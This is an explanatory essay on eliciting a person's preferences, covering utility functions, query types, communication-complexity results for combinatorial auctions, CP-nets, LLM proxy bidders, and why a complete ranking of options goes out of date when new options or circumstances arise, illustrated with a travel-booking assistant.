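# Eliciting a person's full preferences, and why listing every option fails when the environment changes

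## What it means to know everything a person prefers

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. Any system that acts for someone depends on it, whether a travel website or an AI agent with a credit card. The most thorough form is exhaustive enumeration, in which the person ranks every option or assigns each a value before the system acts.

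Suppose a person asks a software assistant to book a return flight to New York and four nights in a hotel. Fares change daily, hotels fill up, and an airline may change its baggage rules before the booking is made. The request also leaves a lot out. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of AI agents on shopping and travel tasks, opens with nearly the same case. The traveller has forgotten to give dates, would accept a layover but not a higher price, and has a budget too low for any available flight. They realise they need checked luggage only when the assistant finds a fare that includes it.

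A request is underspecified when it fits several courses of action and the person wants only some of them. The system then has to guess the unstated preferences, and a lucky guess is hard to tell from understanding. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that use websites while receiving images of what the user sees, four models succeeded in 78 of 112 scored runs. In 69 of those 78, the agent picked its item while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different items. The user had answered a question that settled the choice in only three. A third party can't always work out the missing preferences afterwards, either. *HotelQuEST* (2026) collected statements from the people who wrote its 214 hotel searches about what they had meant, so that judges could grade the answers consistently. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, adding a phase for clarifying questions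 could raise the success rate, but a larger share of the questions were then unnecessary.

### Options, features and orderings

An option is anything the assistant could choose or bring about for the traveller, such as a flight, a hotel room, or a whole itinerary. A feature is a property that differs between options and that the traveller may care about, such as the fare or the number of stopovers.

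The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective evaluations that compare options, in the form "this person prefers X to Y", rather than simply calling X good. A preference ordering arranges a set of options by such comparisons, and theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. People can violate transitivity without being foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the final one.

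A utility function u gives each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive, a standard result that the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* restate. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 300 represent a ranking of three hotels as well as 1, 2 and 3 do.

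In practice, designers usually build the utility function from features. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) gives a flight example with two conditions, that the flight plus the transfer to the airport takes no more than five hours and that there are fewer than two stopovers. Each condition has a weight, and the best flight is the one whose satisfied conditions have the largest total weight. If the time condition has a weight of 2, the stopover condition has a weight of 1, and we add a third condition, a fare under $400, with a weight of 3, then a fast direct flight at $500 scores 3 and a slow flight at $350 with one stopover scores 4. A utility function over features can score options the person has never seen, provided they differ only in ways the function already includes.

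The preference space holds a person's preferences over every option in every circumstance that could arise. A change in circumstances can reverse a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to heat a house or build one. Similarly, the traveller may want the hotel beside the conference centre if the meeting goes ahead and the one beside the park if it is cancelled. A ranking of today's hotels for today's plan covers only a small part of the preference space.

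### Ways of asking

The simplest way to elicit preferences is to ask a person to score one option at a time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a mapping from the thing judged to a number, and its experiments use whole numbers from 1 to 10. A hotel rated 8 ranks above every hotel rated 7 and ties with every other 8. Ratings can therefore sort a long list quickly, but they do little to separate the few options at the top.

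A traveller's choice of one hotel over another reveals which has the higher utility for them, but not by how much or whether either hotel is any good. If utility is a weighted sum of features, choosing hotel x over hotel y means that w · (x − y) ≥ 0, where w is the traveller's weights and x and y are the hotels' features. Each choice rules out all the weights that violate this inequality. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses the same form for people who judge pairs of responses.

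It is not settled whether people find comparisons or ratings easier to give. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier than absolute scores, and it stresses that this is an assumption. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that comparisons become far more effective once it is clear which options are in contention. Part of the disagreement is about how precise a rating has to be. That paper uses only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whereas *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* says an exact utility for each option is "typically too much to ask".

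Decision theorists use a question called the standard gamble to measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, which a bare comparison or a thumbs-up can't do. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, sets the best outcome at a utility of 1 and the worst at 0, then asks whether the person would rather have a given outcome for certain or a lottery between those two extremes. If a traveller prefers a particular hotel to a 70 per cent chance of the best hotel and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that hotel has a utility of at least 0.7 for them. The answer is informative, but most people have never thought about hotels in terms of lotteries.

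A narrower kind of question, the local comparison, varies one small group of features, such as whether a person prefers a large room or a small one, everything else being equal. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls such questions natural and easy to answer. However, they do not show how much room size matters relative to the fare. To learn that, the system has to ask about complete outcomes.

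Asking a person to choose from a set works like asking for several comparisons at once. A traveller who picks one of five hotels reveals a preference for it over each of the other four, but not a ranking of those four.

A rule in words covers more, since it can exclude thousands of options that nobody has examined. Campigotto and colleagues imagine a house buyer who wants a safe area, a garden if there are no parks nearby, a metro station within walking distance and a price of at most 300,000 euros. They turn the request into logical constraints, so the garden clause becomes "a garden or parks nearby". They remark that only a very clear-headed person would put the request so neatly. Even then, some numbers are left unspecified, such as the distance that counts as "close to my parents". People also mean different things by the same word. In *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*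 (Boutilier, 2009), one buyer's "safe" car has front and side airbags and a good crash rating for rear passengers, while another's has particular brakes and high-performance tyres.

The remaining way is to ask an open question, such as "What else matters to you about this trip?" The person can then bring up a feature the system had no field for. Boutilier lists a fixed vocabulary among the drawbacks of the standard question types. But an open answer is useful only if the system can act on it. In a travel case from *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask for clarification, the user wants "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied the phrase into a malformed search, while the trained agent used it to choose an itinerary that satisfied the preference. The case was selected as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it does show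 that an agent can get an answer and still fail to use it.

### How much the system needs to learn

"Learning someone's preferences" can mean at least three tasks, which differ greatly in how much the system has to ask.

Learning the whole ordering is the most ambitious goal, and a booking rarely requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing among five objects who already knows that A is the best does not need to rank the other four. Boutilier similarly argues that a system deciding for a user can ignore the utilities of outcomes that cannot occur, and that some relevant details make too little difference to be worth asking about. If every hotel within reach of the meeting has wireless internet, the assistant does not need to ask whether the user wants it.

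Finding the best available option therefore takes less information than learning everything a person prefers. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) makes a similar distinction in voting between finding the winner, finding the group's whole ranking and finding each voter's complete preferences. Suppose an odd number of travellers must agree on a departure time, and each likes an hour less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. The system needs only each person's favourite to find the winner, because the middle favourite beats every other time in a majority vote.

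Conitzer also notes that the longer list is useful because some alternatives may turn out to be infeasible. If the traveller's first-choice hotel sells out, an assistant with a full ranking can move to the second without asking another question. This supports listing every option when conditions change, but only when the change removes options. A ranking made on Monday doesn't include a hotel that first appears on Tuesday.

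Avoiding a bad choice can require even less information. Boutilier gives a small example that can be applied to three hotels. Suppose that earlier answers leave three utility functions that could be the traveller's. A hotel's shortfall under each function is the gap between its score and the best score under that function.

| | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Utility 3 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
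| Hotel A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Hotel B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Hotel C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The assistant does not know which hotel is best, but it can book Hotel B without asking another question because B is never more than one point short of the best. Economists call this choosing by minimax regret. Under a more cautious rule, the assistant would compare only the hotels' lowest possible scores and book Hotel C, which scores at least 2 but may be six points short of the best. So "avoiding a bad one" also needs a definition, because "bad" could mean bad compared with what was on offer or bad in absolute terms.

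### Too costly, or impossible

Critics of exhaustive enumeration make two different complaints, and they call for different evidence.

One objection is that a patient enough person could finish a fixed list of options, but the effort would be out of proportion to the benefit. Boutilier argues that there are too many quantities to assess, that each demands unreasonable precision, and that assessing them takes computation, thinking time and a loss of privacy. One of his test problems, a car rental, has 61 billion possible configurations. Conitzer adds that people must work out their preferences before they can report them, which may be harder than the reporting. Shorter questions or better assumptions about how features combine could reduce the effort, which may already be low for a small enough list.

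The other complaint is that nobody can finish the list, because new options can always be added. Even a patient traveller cannot rank a fare that the airline has not yet introduced. Every formal preference ordering covers a specified set of options, and Boutilier accordingly starts from a fixed set of choices and a utility function that never changes. When someone plans a trip, however, both the options and the preferences can change. *Trip+* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, updates the traveller's constraints, softer preferences and surroundings from one turn of the conversation to the next.

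How serious this is depends on what is new. A utility function over fares and stopovers can score a new flight with an ordinary fare and one stopover, but it cannot account for a new feature, such as a charge for cabin bags, because it has no weight for that feature. Strictly, an unforeseen option is an option or feature that neither the person nor the system had in mind when the person stated their preferences.

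Campigotto and colleagues list the effort of a full specification alongside the observation that users often cannot define their preferences until they see candidate solutions. These two problems are easy to confuse, but the second is separate from effort and can arise even when the list of options is fixed. A person can face five hotels and have no settled ranking of them, perhaps because they form the preference only while being asked.

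*ACCORD* describes "triggered" preferences, like the wish for checked luggage, that arise only when the agent surfaces the relevant information, and the paper states that direct questioning cannot elicit them. Yet in its sample tasks, the simulated user, a language model playing the customer, is told to reveal such a preference once the agent mentions the relevant value or information. A question that named the luggage allowance would therefore presumably work, though the general question "anything else?" fails. The shopping half of the test uses a fixed catalogue of over a million products. These preferences are new to the user but not to the system, which could in principle ask about the catalogue feature by feature. That interview would be long but finite, and it could not cover a baggage rule that the airline writes next week.

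## How many answers a full specification needs

Suppose the airline writes no new rules, the list of options stays fixed, and the traveller's wishes do not change. An interview could then cover every option, and the question is how long it would take.

If each trip is described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the flight is direct and whether the hotel serves breakfast, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible trips. A traveller could rank them in 1,024! different orders (1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 × ... × 1). A comparison between two trips has two possible answers, so q comparisons can distinguish at most 2^q orders. To determine the full ranking, an assistant therefore needs at least log2(1,024!), or about 8,769, comparisons, however cleverly it picks them. At five seconds each, they would take about twelve hours.

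Finding only the best trip takes fewer questions. The assistant can rule out a trip only after it loses a comparison, and each comparison has one loser, so ruling out all the others takes 1,023 comparisons, or about an hour and a half. If each feature matters independently, so that a traveller who likes direct flights likes them whatever the hotel, ten questions are enough. Those ten answers identify the ideal trip but not the runner-up, so if nobody sells the ideal trip, the assistant doesn't know whether the traveller would rather give up the direct flight or the breakfast.

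The count grows much faster when a person can have several things at once. A bundle is a set of items that one person receives together, and thirty items form 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 bundles. Someone who assigned a value to one bundle every second, without stopping, would need 34 years to finish.

If the traveller's preferences can take any form, the assistant can't safely skip any questions. Suppose it stops after asking for ratings of 1,023 trips, leaving one unrated. Two travellers could give identical answers even though one loathes the remaining trip and the other likes it better than all the rest. Any trip the assistant books will then be wrong for one of them. Computer scientists call this an adversary argument because it imagines an opponent who gives the least helpful answers and chooses the traveller's preferences only at the end. Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication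 Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, concede that this looks like cheating, but reply that the preferences the opponent chooses could have been the real ones from the start.

An assistant can avoid asking about every trip if it accepts one that is probably good. If it asks about 100 trips picked at random and books the best of them, the booking has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of being in the traveller's top 5 per cent, whatever the traveller's preferences. But a high rank doesn't help much if the traveller wants one particular trip and finds the other 1,023 equally dull.

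### Dividing goods between two people

Asking only what a decision requires does not always reduce the number of answers needed. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles as well as on single items, and the auctioneer needs to find only the division of the items that gives the bidders the greatest total value. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, prove that in the worst case finding that division takes as much communication as learning the bidders' full valuations.

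Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide L items. Each privately knows what every bundle is worth to them. They exchange truthful messages until they have established the best division. Because the proof assumes honesty, the difficulty it demonstrates does not come from bluffing.

Nisan and Segal first show that any conversation that establishes the best division also reveals prices. Suppose it ends with Ana taking a flight and Ben a hotel stay. Ana's statements fit several possible valuations, and so do Ben's. Neither can see the other's values, so the division must be best for every pairing of those valuations. For any alternative division, the most Ana could gain by switching therefore cannot exceed the least Ben could lose. A price fits between the two amounts, and the same reasoning yields a price for every bundle.

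They then construct cases where the two amounts are equal, so only one price fits. Ben values a bundle S at v(everything) − v(everything except S), where v is Ana's valuation. The table uses this rule to derive Ben's values from Ana's and Dev's from Carla's.

| | Flight only | Hotel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Dev | 7 | 5 | 10 |

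Ana and Ben get a total of 10 from every possible division, and so do Carla and Dev. Suppose the two pairs had the same conversation, word for word. Since people speak only from their own values, Ana and Dev would also have that conversation, as would Carla and Ben, and all four pairs would end with the same division. Giving the flight to the first person and the hotel to the second is worth a total of 7 for Ana and Dev and 13 for Carla and Ben, while every other division is worth 10 for either pair. No single division is best for both of these pairs, so Ana and Ben's conversation must differ from Carla and Dev's.

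The same reasoning applies to any two valuations that differ on even one bundle. The conversation must be different for every valuation Ana might hold, so it conveys as much as her complete list of 2^L − 1 values. For thirty items, that is more than a billion numbers. Two people never need more than this, because one can report every value and the other can then work out the division.

If a guarantee of half the greatest possible total value is enough, two bidders can give all the items to whoever values the whole lot more. To guarantee anything above half, they must exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal estimate about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing. They also construct some probability distributions under which the expected amount of communication is exponential, though they do not claim that those distributions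 are realistic.

Assumptions about what people want change the number of answers needed by widely varying amounts. If valuations are submodular, meaning that an extra item adds less value the more a person already has, finding the best division of thirty items between two people still takes more than 155 million numbers in the worst case. Under the same assumption, giving each item in turn to whoever reports the larger gain takes only 60 numbers and secures at least half of the greatest possible total value. If the items are identical, so that people care only how many they get, finding the best division of L items takes L numbers, and approximating it to any fixed degree takes a number of bits proportional to log L.

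### One person choosing alone

This worst-case theorem is about dividing goods between people with private values. A traveller booking a holiday has no rival whose values the assistant has to discover, and the prices are public. The assistant could therefore ask a single demand query, which is a question about what someone would buy at given prices. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues credit Nisan with a version of this shortcut for two bidders. When one bidder values every bundle at the sum of its items' values, the auctioneer asks that bidder for the value of each item, presents those values to the other bidder as prices, and asks what the other bidder would buy.

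But the traveller might have to compare a billion bundles in their head to answer. Proofs about communication measure what people say and leave out the thinking they do first. In an example from Nisan and Segal's 2004 paper, two people have to split a set of items evenly. Each person finds any given split either acceptable or not, and each accepts more than half of all the even splits, so at least one split suits both. Thirty items allow about 155 million even splits. An auctioneer who uses demand queries or value queries (which ask what one bundle is worth) may need more than 77 million questions to find a split that suits both. Another method needs only about 3,000 bits of communication. The auctioneer divides the splits into two groups, asks both people how many they would accept in each, keeps a group that must contain a split acceptable to both, and repeats. A computer with a full list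 of acceptable splits could answer easily, but a person would have to draw up the list first.

In *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm consider a software agent that books a holiday for a user called Alice. They conclude that the agent can need a prohibitive number of value queries if her preferences are unrestricted. Because there is no auctioneer, the theorem doesn't settle her case, but the adversary argument applies, at least if the agent must find her best option and may only ask what each bundle is worth. Nisan and Segal warn against reading too much into their result. They compare it to Arrow's theorem, which rules out a perfect voting rule for all possible preferences but doesn't make every real institution useless. They want anyone who proposes an auction design to say which kinds of preferences it works for.

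### Structure that shortens the list

Most people's preferences follow patterns. Someone who likes breakfast at one hotel probably likes it at another, and a model that assumes such patterns requires far fewer answers. The table shows how many answers are needed for the ten yes-or-no features above.

| Model | Assumption | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | Any option can have any value | 1,024 values |
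| Additive utility | A feature adds the same amount whatever the other features are | 10 weights |
| Generalised additive utility | Features interact only within small groups, here eight overlapping groups of three | At most 64 values |
| CP-net | The preference on each feature depends on at most two others, with no circular dependence | At most 35 statements |

Additive utility is a weighted sum, like the traveller's flight scores earlier. It fails when things are worth more or less together than apart. In an example from Zinkevich and colleagues, a flight to Hawaii is worth more with a hotel room there, and less with a flight to the Bahamas on the same day.

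Generalised additive utility allows for such interactions by adding up scores for groups of features. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, so a group of three needs eight values, and eight such groups need 64. A feature can belong to several groups, but the model cannot represent an interaction between features that never share one. Suppose a traveller likes to land early only if the hotel room will be ready, and no group includes both arrival time and check-in time. The model then gives an early landing the same credit whether or not the room will be ready.

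A CP-net, or conditional preference network, does without numbers. *CP-nets* (2011) builds it from statements that hold "everything else being equal", which the paper considers intuitive for users of all types. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the usual example of someone who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. If that person also prefers meat to fish whatever the wine, three statements rank all four dinners:

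- meat with red wine
- meat with white wine
- fish with white wine
- fish with red wine

The assumption fails if the preferred dish also depends on the wine. Suppose the diner wants meat when the wine is red and fish when it is white. Meat with red and fish with white are then each better than any dinner that differs from them in one respect, but the statements don't determine which of the two the diner prefers.

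Even without circular dependence, these statements handle trade-offs poorly because, like local comparisons, they do not show how much one feature matters relative to another. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) restates two relevant results. In a net without circular dependence, a program can find the best option in time proportional to the size of the net, by fixing each feature after the ones it depends on. However, deciding whether the statements imply that one given option beats another is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large net. A CP-net therefore describes an ideal holiday well but is much less helpful when that holiday is unavailable. Its tables also grow quickly if a preference depends on many circumstances.

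### How few questions are enough

A compact description is only useful if the system can obtain it by asking questions that people can answer. Zinkevich and colleagues note that elicitation would be trivial if people could give the system a program that computes their preferences, but that nobody could do this. They ask which compact preferences a system can recover from value queries alone. Computer scientists had already studied this problem as query learning, in which a program works out an unknown function by asking for its value at chosen points.

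One positive result covers preferences that form a tree in which each item appears only once. Some branches add up the values of their items, and others count only the best one. A holidaymaker might add the values of a museum pass and a boat trip, but count only the better of two hotel rooms. The system asks for the value of each item and each pair. If a pair is worth the sum of its parts, the two items meet at an adding branch, and if it is worth only as much as the better item, they meet at a best-of branch. The system can rebuild the whole tree from these answers. Thirty items take 30 + 435 = 465 questions, instead of the roughly one billion needed to ask about every combination. A more elaborate procedure handles branches that are worth nothing unless every part is present, such as a trip that needs both a flight and a room, and the number of questions still grows only with the square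 of the number of items.

Values can still be learned approximately when the tree doesn't fit exactly. If a person's true values always lie within δ of a tree with adding and best-of branches, the learned values for a bundle of s items are off by less than 6δs + δ. With a misfit of up to $5, the error on a four-item bundle stays under $125, which may be acceptable for a holiday but is too large for a lunch. Letting an item appear twice in the tree is a larger departure, and may make the number of value queries exponential again.

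Zinkevich and colleagues also study a case they call Toolbox DNF, which resembles generalised additive utility. A company has m tasks, each with its own value and required set of tools, and a bundle of tools is worth the total value of the tasks it makes possible. The system starts with all n tools and removes them one by one until removing any more would make the bundle worthless, which isolates one task. It then subtracts that task's value and starts again, so it needs on the order of m × n questions. The model fails if the tasks overlap in purpose, as with two medicines for the same disease, which are rarely worth the sum of their separate values.

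Blum and colleagues distinguish learning what people want from making a good decision for them. In one of their examples, a bidder accepts any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one particular bundle of exactly that size. With thirty items, finding the exception can take more than 145 million value queries. Dividing the items well between two such bidders takes about nine queries, because the auctioneer can avoid relying on any bundle that might be the exception.

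They also find a class of preferences for which deciding who gets what is hard, even though each person's wishes would fit on an index card. Suppose 100 items are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. One bidder is happy with any complete row and the other with any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the auctioneer cannot satisfy both. Then a coin is tossed for each item, and each bidder's list gains an eleventh acceptable bundle, all the heads for the row bidder and all the tails for the column bidder. A division that satisfies both now exists, but a value query about a bundle without a complete row or column has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of a yes. On average, the auctioneer needs at least 510 questions to find the division. With 400 items, the average is over half a million.

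Preferences are easier to elicit when the bundles are small. If no bundle on either list has more than log2(n) of the n items, dividing the items at random works surprisingly well. With 32 items, the limit is five items per bundle, so at most ten items matter. Tossing a coin for each item has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending all of those to the right people, and about 4,700 random divisions give a 99 per cent chance of success. The number of questions is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items, but answering them would still take a person hours.

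Since 2011, the Bank of England has used a restricted format in auctions that supply commercial banks with liquidity. Banks submit lists of bids, each stating prices and a quantity. Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío (2020), in *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries*, show how a program could draw up such a list by asking a bidder what they would buy at various prices. If positive bids are enough to express the bidder's demand, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the list. Some demands also need negative bids, which cancel parts of other bids and which the Bank does not accept. For these demands, the number of questions can grow faster than any polynomial.

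### Auctions that ask as they go

Worst cases may be rare, so tests on more ordinary valuations are also useful. *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002) tested an auctioneer that asks one question at a time and stops when it can prove that a division of the items is the best. Auction houses do not publish bidders' full valuations, so a program drew each bidder's value for each bundle at random, subject to free disposal, the assumption that an extra item never makes a bundle worth less.

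Free disposal lets the auctioneer infer limits on the values of bundles it hasn't asked about. If a bidder values four items at 50, no subset of the four can be worth more than 50 to that bidder. The auctioneer tracks a lower and an upper bound on each bidder's value for every bundle, skips questions whose answers it can infer, and chooses its next question at random from the bundles each bidder might still receive. With two bidders and ten items, it asked an average of 361 of 2,046 possible questions over ten runs, or a little over 17 per cent. This share fell as the number of items rose. Mixing in questions about which of two bundles a bidder prefers, each counted as a tenth of a value query, reduced the average total to the equivalent of 324 value queries.

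These savings depend on how the auctioneer chooses the next question. When it picked at random from all bundles, including those a bidder could no longer receive, it asked almost every possible question. The savings also depend on free disposal. Without it, an auctioneer using only value queries has to ask about every bundle because, as in the earlier adversary argument, any bundle it leaves out might be worth any amount.

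The number of questions asked can grow even as their share of all possible questions shrinks. Two bidders and twenty items allow about 2.1 million questions, so even 1 per cent would be 21,000. Hudson and Sandholm deliberately made their random valuations demanding. They did not use the existing test problems because bidders in them want only a few bundles, which makes communication easy from the start. Many shoppers probably also want only a few bundles.

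Later systems no longer prove that a division is the best one. They train a model on each bidder's answers, ask about the bundles the model predicts the bidder will receive, and stop after a fixed number of questions. Maruo and Kashima (2024), in *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants*, let the models for different bidders share information. In a simulated spectrum auction with 196 items and more than 30 bidders, this produced better divisions than training the models separately. There are too many bundles of 196 items to list, so the models must estimate nearly all the values from the few that bidders report.

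### Language models that answer for the bidder

Researchers have recently tried using a language model to answer most of the questions on a person's behalf. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) places a language model between the bidder and the auction. Bidders describe what they want in ordinary language, and the proxy combines their descriptions with an established query-learning method to build an approximate valuation. In a test sandbox, the best design reached approximately efficient divisions with a fifth of the queries that the query-learning method needed without a language model. There is still little evidence about how well this works for bidders with real money at stake.

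*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to university courses, where places are limited and students care about combinations of courses. The existing way of reporting preferences is restrictive and mentally demanding, according to the paper. Students instead write a description of their preferences, and a language model uses it to answer the assignment mechanism's questions for them. The description can mention that two courses complement each other or cover a whole category of courses at once.

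These proxies reduce the number of answers a person has to give, which helps if reading and rating bundles is the main burden. But a 200-word description contains roughly 10,000 bits, while thirty courses form over a billion bundles, so the proxy has to infer most of the values from assumptions about what students generally want. A student with an unusual reason for avoiding Tuesday mornings therefore has to think to mention it. In effect, the language model's assumptions replace the additivity or CP-net used in older methods, but nobody has written them down.

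## Why a finished list goes out of date

Suppose a traveller completes the interview and the assistant correctly ranks every trip on sale. Several days may pass before it books one. In that time, a hotel could sell out, the meeting could be cancelled, an airline could introduce a charge that nobody had imagined, or the traveller could start to want a different kind of trip.

These changes affect the ranking in different ways. If a hotel sells out, the ranking is still correct and the assistant moves to the next option. If the meeting falls through, the assistant needs a different ranking, which the traveller could have supplied in advance if anyone had asked. The new charge creates trips that aren't in the ranking, and no interview could have covered them. If the traveller's wishes change, the ranking still accurately records what they used to want, so someone has to decide whether the assistant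 should keep following it.

### Options that sell out and return

A traveller doesn't need to rank many hotels to allow for some being sold out. If each hotel has an even chance of being full, independently of the others, the traveller's ten favourites will all be full about once in a thousand trips, so ranking hundreds more adds almost nothing. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because a large conference can fill every hotel in a neighbourhood on the same day. A traveller whose favourites are all in that neighbourhood needs to rank a few elsewhere too.

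Availability can also be a clue that something else has changed. If the hotels around the conference centre suddenly have rooms again, the organisers may have cancelled the conference, which would make the ranking wrong for another reason.

### Circumstances that multiply the rankings

A ranking is correct for one set of circumstances. If the traveller would choose differently depending on whether the meeting goes ahead, the assistant needs two rankings. If it also matters whether a colleague comes along, it needs four, and every further yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number. Ten such circumstances require 1,024 rankings. Ranking the 1,024 trips in the earlier example took at least 8,769 comparisons, so if the rankings have nothing in common, the traveller would have to make about nine million comparisons, which would take 17 months without a break at five seconds each.

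The number of cases also grows quickly when events happen in sequence. If a journey has ten legs, and each can run on time, run late or be cancelled, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible histories, and a complete plan has to cover what the traveller would want after each. Assumptions can reduce this number. There are 66 cases if the traveller cares only about how many legs were late and how many were cancelled, and three if only the latest leg matters. But the order often matters, because a cancellation on the first leg leaves the traveller at home, while one on the ninth leaves them in an unfamiliar city.

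Only one of the 59,049 histories will happen, and an assistant that waits can ask about that one alone. Planning ahead is therefore worth the effort mainly when the traveller will be hard to reach or will have to answer in a hurry. Someone asleep on a plane can't choose a new connection, but two or three instructions given before departure might save them a night in an airport.

### How far a utility function over features reaches

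A designer could reply that the assistant should collect a utility function over the features of trips instead of a ranking of trips, because it could then evaluate a new trip without asking more questions. The economist Kelvin Lancaster complained in 1966, in a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, that even a complete map of a consumer's preferences among existing goods "provides absolutely no information about the new preference map" once another good appears. He proposed treating goods as collections of characteristics and defining preferences over those characteristics.

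The reply is correct for many new options. A flight that went on sale this morning might take four and a half hours, have one stopover and cost $380. It would meet all three conditions in the earlier scoring example, so it would score 6, more than either flight there. The function can also include circumstances. If the weight on each of ten features depends on whether the meeting goes ahead, the assistant needs twenty weights, which is far less work than two rankings of 1,024 trips.

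Some new features cause no trouble either. If the airline adds a $45 charge for cabin bags, the $380 flight costs $425 and loses the 3 points for a fare under $400. The traveller doesn't need to mention bags, because the charge matters only through the price, and the assistant already has a weight for that. Dekel and colleagues (1998) make a similar point about driving to work. Construction sites, ambulances and petrol stations could all affect the choice of route, and nobody considers all of them. As long as the driver has a good estimate of how long each route takes, it doesn't matter which of these they foresaw.

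The function can go wrong when a new feature matters for its own sake. Suppose some airlines begin to allow phone calls throughout the flight. The function has no weight for this, so it scores flights as if the traveller were indifferent to calls. How many points the traveller can lose as a result depends on how much the feature's value varies between the available flights. If the best and worst cases differ by r points, and the feature only adds to or subtracts from the old score, then the flight with the highest old score is at most r points short of the best. No other flight has a higher old score, so any advantage another flight has must come from the phone calls and can't exceed r. If every airline allows calls, r is zero and the ranking of flights does not change, although the traveller may now prefer the train.

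This bound is reassuring, but nobody can estimate r for a feature nobody has thought of. The bound also assumes that the new feature doesn't change the old weights. A traveller who dislikes flights of more than five hours may prefer an eight-hour overnight flight once the seats turn into beds. Adding a weight for beds isn't enough, because the weight on journey time must change too.

### What a question cannot mention

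Being uncertain about something is different from being unaware of it. Decision theorists usually represent uncertainty with a list of states, each a full description of how things might turn out. If a traveller is unsure whether the pilots will strike, their list includes states with a strike and states without one, and they divide probability between the two. If the traveller has never thought of a strike, none of their states mention one. They have no view about strikes, which is different from thinking a strike has zero probability.

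A single list of states that the person knows in full can't represent distinctions the person is missing. One solution is to use several lists, some of which describe states in more detail than others. In the least detailed list, a state might record only whether a flight is late. A more detailed list also records whether there is a cabin-bag charge, which splits each of the original states into two. The person reasons with the list they have, and only someone with a more detailed list can see which distinctions that person is missing.

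On this view, an assistant that asks a specific question is dividing its own list into groups and asking which group is right, or what the person would want in each. If its list doesn't mention cabin-bag charges, it can't ask about them, no matter how many questions it asks. If the assistant knows about the charge and the traveller doesn't, the assistant can bring it up, which is how the "triggered" preferences in *ACCORD* come out. If the traveller knows and the assistant doesn't, an open question gives the traveller a chance to mention it. If neither has thought of it, both kinds of question fail until the charge appears on a booking page, when a single question may be enough.

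### Paying to keep options open

People can still prepare for surprises they can't name, for example by buying a refundable ticket. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, which are sets of options a person will choose from later. Someone with a preference for flexibility finds a menu at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer a menu of two options to a menu with either one alone.

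Suppose the traveller can reserve a room at a quiet hotel, a central hotel, or both, and will choose where to stay on the day. They may be in either of two moods when they choose.

| Rooms held | Value if tired | Value if sociable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hotel only | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Central hotel only | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The value of a menu x is V(x) = Σ_s max U(b, s), where the sum is over moods s and the maximum is over options b in the menu. A traveller who knew they would be tired would gain nothing from holding the second room, so paying for both shows that they can imagine wanting either. Kreps proved that anyone whose choices between menus satisfy fairly weak conditions acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes, like the moods here. The list doesn't include what would cause each taste, so the traveller can value the central hotel without being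 able to explain why they might want it.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, point out that Kreps's result doesn't determine a unique list of future tastes. If a traveller always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one and doesn't care which hotels are on it, two quite different lists fit that behaviour equally well. Each entry below gives a hotel's values under the three tastes on that list.

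| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Hotel B | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Hotel C | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

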